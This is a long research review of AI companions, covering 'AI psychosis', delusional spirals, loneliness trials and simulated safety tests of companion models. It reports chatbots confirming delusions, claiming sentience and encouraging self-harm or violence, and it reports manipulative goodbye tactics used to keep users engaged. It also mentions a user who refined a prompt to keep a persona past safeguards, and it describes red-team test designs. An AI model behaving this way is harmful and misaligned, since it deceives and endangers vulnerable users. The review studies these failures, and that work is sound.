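Journalists and some researchers use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the term is a poor one because it groups very different conditions. One published definition covers any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after intense use of AI, which would include insomnia and ordinary anxiety. People also apply the label to the death of Adam Raine, although public accounts of his case centre on suicidal thoughts, not delusions.

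Delusions don't make up a new illness just because they share a subject, either. Someone with schizophrenia and someone with Alzheimer's disease may both believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different treatment. Delusions have featured the technology of their time for at least two centuries. In 1810, a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and music into their delusions.

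Nielsen and Osler also object to the term *folie à deux*. In the classic condition, an ill person passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not ill. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, so the comparison is only figurative. They worry that the language of psychosis could shame people who are simply attached to a companion and make them less likely to seek help.

These are good reasons not to use "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, but they do little to weaken the case for a feedback loop. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand for playing a character. Carlbring and Andersson themselves accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking. A film can't reinforce it in this way, because its script doesn't adapt to the viewer. Nielsen and Osler also see a practical reason to keep "AI psychosis" in public debate, because it draws attention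 to the companies' design choices. "Delusional spiral" is the better term for research, since it describes what happens to a belief without diagnosing the person.

A more serious objection, which also applies to many of the reported cases, is that the illness may already have been developing, in which case the user's messages would have grown stranger whatever the chatbot replied. Nielsen and Osler add that chatbots are so widely used that there should be many more cases if they could readily cause psychosis in healthy people. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, concludes that AI has not been shown to have caused a delusion in any reported case. The AI may have triggered the illness, made it worse or merely become part of it.

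The absence of an obvious surge is evidence against a large effect on healthy people. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect, or one confined to people who are already vulnerable, because nobody would notice a modest rise without carefully counting new cases. Several psychiatrists therefore take a middle position. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the stress-vulnerability model, in which illness emerges when stress acts on an existing weakness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users' vulnerabilities interact with sycophancy and false information from the chatbot.

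Real conversations also provide some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other. In chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found that the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's next delusional message, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A chatbot that only echoed the user would be unlikely to produce this result. But the result does not prove that the chatbot's messages caused the delusional ones, because an unrecorded change, such as several nights without sleep, could still have affected what the user wrote later.

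Nielsen and Osler's last objection is that focusing on beliefs may miss a deeper change. People's sense of what is real depends partly on living among others who see things differently and sometimes correct them. A companion can seem like another person while offering no independent view of the world. Over time, they suggest, a user could come to feel at home in a private world and increasingly distant from the one they share with others. They call this "existential drift". Some users might feel torn between the two worlds, while others might notice nothing because the companion makes them feel that they still have company.

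Ines could drift like this without believing anything false. She might know that Marek is software and that Ana is fond of her, yet her evenings with him might still feel real while lunch with Ana feels like a scene from someone else's life. A safeguard designed to detect delusions would miss this because her beliefs are accurate.

Nielsen and Osler acknowledge that their account is speculative. It is also harder to test than a claim about beliefs, because researchers can count how often someone states a false belief but have no agreed measure of how real the shared world feels. The two approaches are still compatible. The dependence loop already includes growing attachment and shrinking human contact, and existential drift may describe how that process feels to the user. What makes the drift possible may also help lonely people, since feeling heard by a companion can be a comfort whether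 or not the companion is conscious.

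## What do studies of real users show?

Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness for a while, and some people use one to practise things they find hard to say to anyone else. Trials lasting three or four weeks have found little overall change in wellbeing. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, but no study has established that heavy use makes them lonelier. Records from people who came to harm contain much more alarming conversations, though researchers collected those records because something had gone wrong.

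### Records from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat records of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The records came through a survey and the Human Line Project, and some of the people had already told their stories to journalists. The records contained 391,562 messages, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so they mostly show a general assistant that had become a confidant or partner.

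The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model check every message for them. In a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the rates are approximate. Two researchers checked every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and told users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation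 may also be more likely to turn romantic.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in response to only 16.7%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%, so the true rate is unclear. In one conversation, a man believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he would kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge with her beside him.

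Another participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. In effect, this user had written a character card for a general assistant, so a company may be running a companion even if it never meant to sell one.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Moore and colleagues left out records that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of people who had talked to chatbots for months without harm. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* reports that the spirals ruined relationships and careers, and that one participant died by suicide. The transcripts can't show whether these things would have happened without the chatbot.

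### How companions reply to distress

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied less extreme conversations from two sources. Users had donated 98 Character.AI and 47 Replika transcripts. In a separate study, 110 people who already used companions talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and had minimal instructions. Both datasets came from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which found that people's view of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the GPT-4.1 chatbot.

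Chu and colleagues sorted each user message into one of five states, including distress about outside events, inner distress and requests for help. They sorted the replies into seven types, such as practical advice, comfort and follow-up questions. They then estimated

π(a | s)

which is the probability that the chatbot gives reply type a when the user is in state s. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from a system's behaviour to the preferences that would explain it. Overall, it predicted replies in new conversations about as well as simply counting past replies did, so the results don't depend much on the complicated method.

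When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to offer practical advice than Replika (by 30 percentage points) or Character.AI (by 25). Replika most often asked a follow-up question. Character.AI had no typical response, probably because the transcripts covered 112 different characters. The comparison can't show how much a persona changed the replies, because the researchers couldn't see the character cards and the products had different users in different circumstances.

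Only the GPT-4.1 conversations could show change over time. Among replies to inner distress, the share that were follow-up questions fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The share that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or challenged them rose by 3.7 points a week. Boundary-setting made up 55% of this increase, referral 37% and real challenge only 8%. Users were about as likely to be distressed in the fourth week as in the first, so a change in the mix of their messages doesn't explain the trend.

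Chu and colleagues interpret the trend as the chatbot gradually engaging less with users' distress. But the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so it may have had less need to ask questions. The researchers didn't measure whether users felt better or worse after these replies. The trend comes from four weekly sessions with a general assistant that wasn't playing a character.

GPT-4.1 and Replika treated the most vulnerable users differently. GPT-4.1 asked users with higher levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness fewer follow-up questions about outside troubles. Replika asked such users more questions about inner distress and agreed with their beliefs less often. The groups were small, and Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

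### How common is overreliance?

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adults, after excluding those that were purely storytelling. Chu and colleagues probably used some of the same transcripts. Three to five people read each one, looking for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm. They counted harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so a user's sadness about a divorce didn't count on its own.

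At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and visible harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of all user messages, and five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages that showed them.

The 63.2% figure does not estimate how many users are overreliant, because the two most common behaviours were treating the AI as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, which many people do without any problem. Compulsive or exclusive use, which is closer to what the researchers mean by overreliance, was much rarer. Users claimed in five transcripts that only the AI could meet their needs and in five that they had no need to talk to others, while compulsive returning appeared once. Some of this use may not show up in transcripts, because a person who opens an app forty times a day doesn't necessarily mention it.

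Help and harm often appeared in the same relationship. One user told a companion it had helped keep them alive, and later felt guilty about not making enough time for it. Another was relieved to talk about her family, but when the chatbot suggested a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one. A third had just discovered that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and Replika responded by asking his name. He told it to pretend to be human for once. Replika's question hurt him because it was careless, so a colder companion would not have helped.

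Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three openly available models could detect the behaviours. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. Every set-up missed every case of the other two, which were compulsive returning and having no need to talk to others. A companion company would probably want to catch both.

A larger share of the detectors' alerts would also be false in real use than in the test, which had one positive example for every four negative ones. Claims that only the AI would do appeared 16 times in 12,726 user messages. If a detector caught 90% of such claims and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages, about 92% of its alerts in the test would be correct. Across the full transcripts, it would raise about 14 correct alerts and 254 false ones, so only about 5% would be correct. A single alert is therefore a poor reason to interrupt someone, and Nguyen and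 colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up.

### What teenagers write about companions

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined how young people on Reddit describe their AI companions. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 communities, using keywords and a language model to find those that teenagers had probably written about attachment to chatbots. They extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar quotations, and the researchers interpreted the groups.

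Many posts describe benefits. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. A third found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly. Several valued getting support without a parent's permission or an appointment.

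Some of the same features caused trouble. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Reminding users that they are talking to software may therefore do little for those who already know this but still feel obliged to the chatbot.

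The posts also show that a chatbot can fail to stay in character. One user set up a chatbot as a parent figure, but it kept making the relationship sexual. Another user told a character that had begun flirting that they were underage, and it kept flirting. Staying in the parental role would have been safer in the first case, but in the second the model needed to stop the scene.

The study can't show how common any of this is among teenagers. The researchers chose keywords and quotations with dependence in mind, and people who post about a companion are probably more attached than most. Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. The posts also can't show that a chatbot caused the changes their writers describe.

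### What happens when users say goodbye

The guilt in some of those posts could come partly from how companions respond when users leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, 11.5% included a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

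The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps after four short exchanges. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chats and the researchers supplied the farewell lines, though they call these "real farewells" in their abstract. Two of the researchers classified the replies, looking for tactics such as guilt, teasing the user with a secret, or refusing to let them go.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
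|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps was 37.4%. MiniMax's use of session length in training may not explain Talkie's high rate, because Chai also tuned its model to be engaging and had a much lower rate. The audit can't separate the effects of training from those of the characters, since a clingy girlfriend character would naturally object to a goodbye. Similarly, if Ines told Marek she was leaving to meet Ana, begging her to stay would suit his jealous personality. A companion can let people leave without pressing them to stay, as Flourish does.

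De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. People who got the ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer, but by less.

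Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages, so a company would be wrong to count them as a sign of satisfaction. The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the other tactics worked mainly through anger, as users argued with or corrected the chatbot. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75.4% of users said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

This is strong evidence that a manipulative goodbye can briefly delay someone, but weaker evidence about dependence, because the participants were paid strangers in a single conversation. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same character every night for eight months.

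### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Several experiments suggest that AI companions reduce loneliness, at least briefly. In one from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes with one of three chatbots: a caring companion, a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, or a chatbot that could help only with simple tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. All three used GPT-4, so the comparison tested the companion's manner rather than the underlying model.

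*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Users felt less lonely both after single conversations and over a week, and the relief seemed to come from feeling heard. The review also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion had better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not.

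People may still benefit more from talking to other people. In another experiment covered by the review, daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI. Each pair of peers had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage. For someone with nobody to text, it is more useful to compare texting an AI with being alone.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups showed no significant overall difference in social health or relationships. This is evidence against moderate daily use having a large effect, good or bad, but a trial of this size could miss a small effect, or a serious one in a few people.

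People who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it had a bigger impact on their social lives. This doesn't show that treating a chatbot as human is harmful, because the main measure of impact ignored direction, and an improved friendship and a damaged one could get the same score. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how human-like Replika seemed, so some other trait might explain both responses.

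Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing the companion's manner. They steered Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very keen on a relationship. The keen versions expressed emotions and claimed personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

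The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, their users felt about 10 points more understood than users of the distant versions, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also wanted AI companionship more in future. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, because the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

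People's enjoyment faded as their attachment grew. The relationship-seeking versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but this shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Across all versions, 23% of people wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one more for every 11.

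Kirk and colleagues found that mood improved slightly after chats with the keen versions, but they detected no benefit to emotional or social health after a month. People assigned to emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Emotional conversations could have done harm, or political ones could have helped more. The trial had no randomly assigned group without AI conversations. A further 1,506 people had only one conversation, but the researchers didn't assign them to that group at random.

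There is fairly good evidence both that AI companions provide brief comfort and that a warmer manner can make users attached. Compared with the average person in these trials, someone who is very isolated could benefit more from that warmth or become more dependent.

### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of chatbot use and loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

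People who spent more time chatting ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But the participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. The researchers did assign voice and topic, and the preregistered questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, were about the effects of those two. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk for hours.

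The assigned conditions gave mixed results. With time spent held constant, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but the advantage faded with heavier use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Even these comparisons need care, because people with the expressive voice talked for longer (6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text). Since the voice itself changed how long people talked, holding time constant can distort the voice's apparent effect.

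Average loneliness fell over the month, but every participant had a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

Heavy users can be lonelier than light users even if chatting reduces loneliness. Suppose lonely people start at 3 on a four-point loneliness scale, chat for 20 minutes a day and improve to 2.8. Less lonely people start at 2, chat for 5 minutes a day and improve to 1.9. The heavy users are still lonelier at the end, although they improved more.

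Fang and colleagues dealt with that problem by accounting for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for changes during the study. If Ines lost her job in the second week, she might become lonelier and talk to Marek more. The job loss would have caused both, but the data would show only that her use and her loneliness had risen together.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for much longer in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 adults, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that companions displace human company, as in the dependence loop where Ines keeps cancelling on Ana.

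However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so people might have lost company first and turned to a character afterwards. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with later wellbeing. The estimated effect through reduced human contact was also small, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The study lost 62.9% of its participants, and heavier users and people with higher initial wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing responses.

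*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises work by Yuan and colleagues, who interviewed users and analysed social media posts in a quasi-experiment, a study that looks for cause and effect without random assignment. In the interviews, users described emotional validation and chances to rehearse social situations. The posts, however, showed increases in several kinds of adverse psychological expression among companion users. Both findings can be true, but the increases could also be due to something else that changed when people took up a companion.

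Randomly assigning how much people use a companion is the clearest way to test whether use affects loneliness. Researchers couldn't ethically push vulnerable people into talking to a companion for hours, but they could invite heavy users to cut down and randomly choose who starts now and who waits a month. If the first group became less lonely than those still waiting, heavy use was probably contributing to their loneliness. If they became lonelier, the companion was probably helping. Daily measurements would also show whether Ines talks to Marek more after a lonely day or feels lonelier after a long conversation with him.

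## How do companion models behave in tests with simulated vulnerable users?

Researchers can't ethically let a person in crisis talk to a companion just to see whether it fails, so they usually have a language model play the person. In one such test, ten models played companion characters and behaved unsafely in 4% to 43% of conversations, depending on the model. In other tests, some general assistants did fairly well even with suicidal or deluded users, while Character.AI and Replika did badly. None of these tests shows how much of the trouble comes from playing a character.

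### How a simulated test works

A typical test uses three models. The first plays the user, following a description of a person and their situation. The second, which is being tested, plays the companion from a character card. The third reads the transcript and judges whether the companion did anything harmful.

Liao and colleagues built their test, CompanionEval, around 13 kinds of harm, from encouraging suicide to manipulating the user. Claude Opus 5 divided these into 135 specific behaviours, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial, and the researchers checked the list by hand. For each kind of harm, GPT-4o invented 100 users, each with a suitable companion and a two-sentence scenario meant to expose the harmful behaviour, which produced 1,300 settings in total. The instructions for writing companions suggested familiar types from character apps, including the possessive lover.

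Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users, with instructions to provoke a specified behaviour and to "keep advancing the pressure" if the companion offered reassurance or tried to calm things down. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the transcripts and marked a conversation unsafe if even one reply showed the target behaviour, whatever the companion wrote afterwards.

### Ten models in character

The researchers ran the 1,300 settings at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations.

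| Model | Average of four lengths | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 | 1.24 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.70 | 3.49 | 8.12 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 6.99 | 2.72 | 9.86 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.97 | 3.73 | 9.62 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 11.54 | 2.63 | 18.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.20 | 9.00 | 32.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.33 | 12.02 | 38.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.48 | 16.93 | 49.84 |
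| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 40.63 | 23.18 | 51.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.18 | 23.02 | 57.91 |
| All ten | 20.68 | 9.80 | 28.14 |

Open models were not consistently worse than closed ones. MiMo, which anyone can download, did about as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The worst results came mostly from cheap or old models, such as GPT-4o mini from 2024 and Qwen3-32B from 2025. The list leaves out the most capable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the high rates are weak evidence of how the best current models behave.

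### Do companions get worse as a conversation goes on?

The average unsafe rate rose from 9.80% at one turn to 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. Only 16.42% of the seven-turn conversations that failed did so on the first turn, so a test that sends a single message would miss most of these failures.

This doesn't mean that the companions became less careful with each turn. A seven-turn conversation gives the model seven chances to fail, and one failure is enough. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the rate after seven turns would be

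1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ ≈ 51%

The actual rate was much lower, so failures were concentrated in some conversations while others stayed safe under repeated pressure. New failures also became rarer later in the conversations. About 40% of the failing conversations first failed on turn two or three, 28% on turn four or five, and 16% on turn six or seven.

The figure for first-turn failures may also be too low. It implies that about 4.6% of seven-turn conversations failed on the first turn (16.42% of the 28.14% that failed), yet 9.80% of one-turn conversations failed. Liao and colleagues generated new conversations for each length, but the simulated user's published instructions don't specify a length, so the opening messages should have been similar. A likely explanation is that in longer transcripts the judge quoted a blatant later failure and passed over a milder first one. If the one-turn rate also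 applies to the seven-turn conversations, about 35% of their failures began on the first turn, and most still began later.

### The harms that remain in the safest models

The five safest models did worst on what Liao and colleagues call relational harms, which are disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Their unsafe rate averaged 9.54% across these four categories and 6.37% across the other nine, which include self-harm, hate speech and drug abuse. The researchers conclude that a model can be good at avoiding dangerous content and still be an unsafe companion.

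Infidelity accounts for almost all of that difference. It means behaviour that a user could reasonably experience as cheating, such as the companion expressing love for someone else. The other three relational harms averaged an unsafe rate of about 6.5%, much the same as the remaining nine harms. The unsafe rate for infidelity was 28.11% for MiniMax-M3, 27.00% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 17.00% for MiMo, 13.00% for GLM and 7.75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Infidelity also makes up more than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures.

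A companion that claims to have fallen in love with someone else could badly hurt a user who depends on it. But characters in love stories have rivals and former lovers, so a model can write that line without misjudging any danger. The result is stronger evidence that models fail to account for how a plot twist might affect an attached user than that they fail to detect a crisis.

### Distress and delusion together

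In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, adding a delusion to a user's distress made the smaller models much less likely to suggest help, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did well either way. Some of the deluded users believed that the AI was sentient or godlike, some depended on it emotionally, and others believed they had a spiritual mission. Qwen3.6-27B played all of these users. Varying how long each stage of distress lasted made no detectable difference to the average results.

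In conversations with stages of equal length, OLMo suggested help in 37.2% of its final-stage replies to users who were distressed but not deluded, and in 8.3% of those to users who were both. Spiritual delusions led to the most harmful replies. Claude often suggested help as soon as a deluded user showed mild distress.

The weaker models still sounded kind. Among the open models' replies that validated a deluded user's feelings, 73% to 81% also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was only distressed. An evaluator who scored these replies for empathy alone could rate many dangerous ones highly.

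The study included no conversations with users who were deluded but not distressed, so it can't show whether delusion combined with distress is worse than delusion alone. The comparison with distress alone is also imperfect, because two raters with clinical training agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels for which messages contained delusions (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mislabelled messages would probably make the difference between the two versions look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as OLMo's.

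Aquilina and colleagues also tried making the four open models assess the user in a separate step before replying. Assessing distress made the models less likely to enable harm, but the benefit largely disappeared when the user was deluded. Assessing delusion and then writing guidance for the reply reduced how often the models confirmed delusions. However, this step helps little if the model can't recognise a delusion, and OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages. The smallest Llama wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed.

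### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used excerpts from real conversations instead of simulated users. The 589 excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, came from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They were taken from the same chat records that Moore and other colleagues had analysed earlier.

For each user message, the model being tested received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 checked that reply for 16 behaviours. The researchers set the reply aside and moved on to the user's next real message, so every model received the same messages.

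The models differed widely. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 11.2% of scored replies from GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% from GPT-5.4 and about 70% from a version of Grok 4.20 without step-by-step reasoning. Relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4 mini to 53.4% for Grok. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies, about twice the 13.6% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer in this respect.

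A model that rarely endorses delusions can still respond poorly to danger. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies scored for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

All the models showed less delusional behaviour than the original chatbots, which showed it in 86.2% of scored replies. But the researchers had chosen these stretches of conversation because they contained the behaviour, so new replies would probably show less of it even from the same model. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, it scored 50.3%. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is still a large improvement on that fairer baseline. The rerun lacked any memories and hidden instructions the original product had used, so the test may understate how much delusional behaviour real products show.

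Some behaviour was worse with longer conversation histories. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This could reflect the persona drift that Lu and colleagues studied. But a message with 350 others before it comes from late in a long conversation, and such messages may have been harder to answer well.

In its hidden reasoning, a larger Qwen model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. It had no character card. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model produces a reply, but here the model used the fiction as a reason to go along with a user whose belief was probably sincere.

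### Attachment and suicidal crisis

In Ines's case, the risk is growing dependence rather than delusion. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight general assistants respond as a user becomes attached. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adults, including Ray, a 58-year-old widower looking for something to do. Each began with an ordinary request. Over up to 12 turns, the user then treated the chatbot as human, declared affection for it, handed decisions to it, or did all three. In a control version, the same user did none of this.

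A judge scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. Average scores across all versions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. When users did all three things, six models scored significantly higher than in the control, but the two Claude models did not. Models from the same company behaved alike regardless of size, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter more than scale.

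Singh and colleagues had both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 score every reply. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, but they disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a given kind of pressure had raised a given model's score. Claude gave a score of 0 to 52.4% of replies and GPT-5.2 to only 8.9%, which left GPT-5.2's scores less room to rise. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the size of any effect.

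*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products as the public gets them, including any hidden instructions and filters the companies had added. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly person, and each had two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it.

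GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behaviour in the replies to simulated users, such as validating hopelessness or taking the place of human contact. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, and the general assistants averaged 5.0. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, but each had at least one flag in nearly half its conversations. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 without any companion character, so a general assistant can do about as badly as a companion app. The companion apps were much more likely to glorify suicide or encourage the next step when users were planning it than when users were only thinking about it.

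### What the rates mean

These percentages don't estimate how often companions harm real people. Real users change the subject, make jokes and end the conversation, but every user in CompanionEval has a problem chosen to expose a particular harm, and the model playing that user is set up to make the companion fail.

The results depend heavily on which model plays the user. Liao and colleagues compared four models on a subset of settings and found an overall unsafe rate of 5.13% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because it exposed the most failures. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tried seven models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because it rarely refused to play someone in a high-risk situation. Both choices make sense for finding faults, but they make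 the results less representative of ordinary use.

The order of the safest models is also uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna failed less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini simulated the user (3.10% against 6.98%), but slightly more often when Luna simulated the user (6.92% against 6.20%). The second difference amounts to one conversation in about 130. The gap between these two models and GPT-4o mini was much larger and appeared with all four simulated users.

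The CompanionEval judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 390 conversations, with a kappa of 0.95. Kappa was lower for Gemini 3.8 Flash's conversations, at 0.79, because a few disagreements reduce it more when failures are rare.

The tests could also understate the danger. A conversation of seven turns, or even 20, fits into one evening, and the simulated users had not spent months talking to their companions. Some failures may appear only after a user has told the companion a great deal and come to rely on it.

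### With and without the persona

CompanionEval always includes a character card, while Aquilina's, Moore's and Singh's tests never do, so none of them isolates the persona's effect. Comparing results between the tests wouldn't isolate it either, because their users, harms and judges differ.

In a test of public products, Liao, Lim and colleagues ran the same Character.AI model as a Best Friend, a Therapist and a Bully Cheerleader. These three characters and Replika all averaged between 12.0 and 17.4 flags per conversation. Even the friendliest did far worse than GPT-5.5, so bad results don't require a hostile character. The test only compares one character with another, so it doesn't separate the persona's effect from the underlying model's, although the researchers write that it does. Because there was no run without a character, the high counts could come from the model itself, from the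 app's hidden instructions or from playing any character at all.

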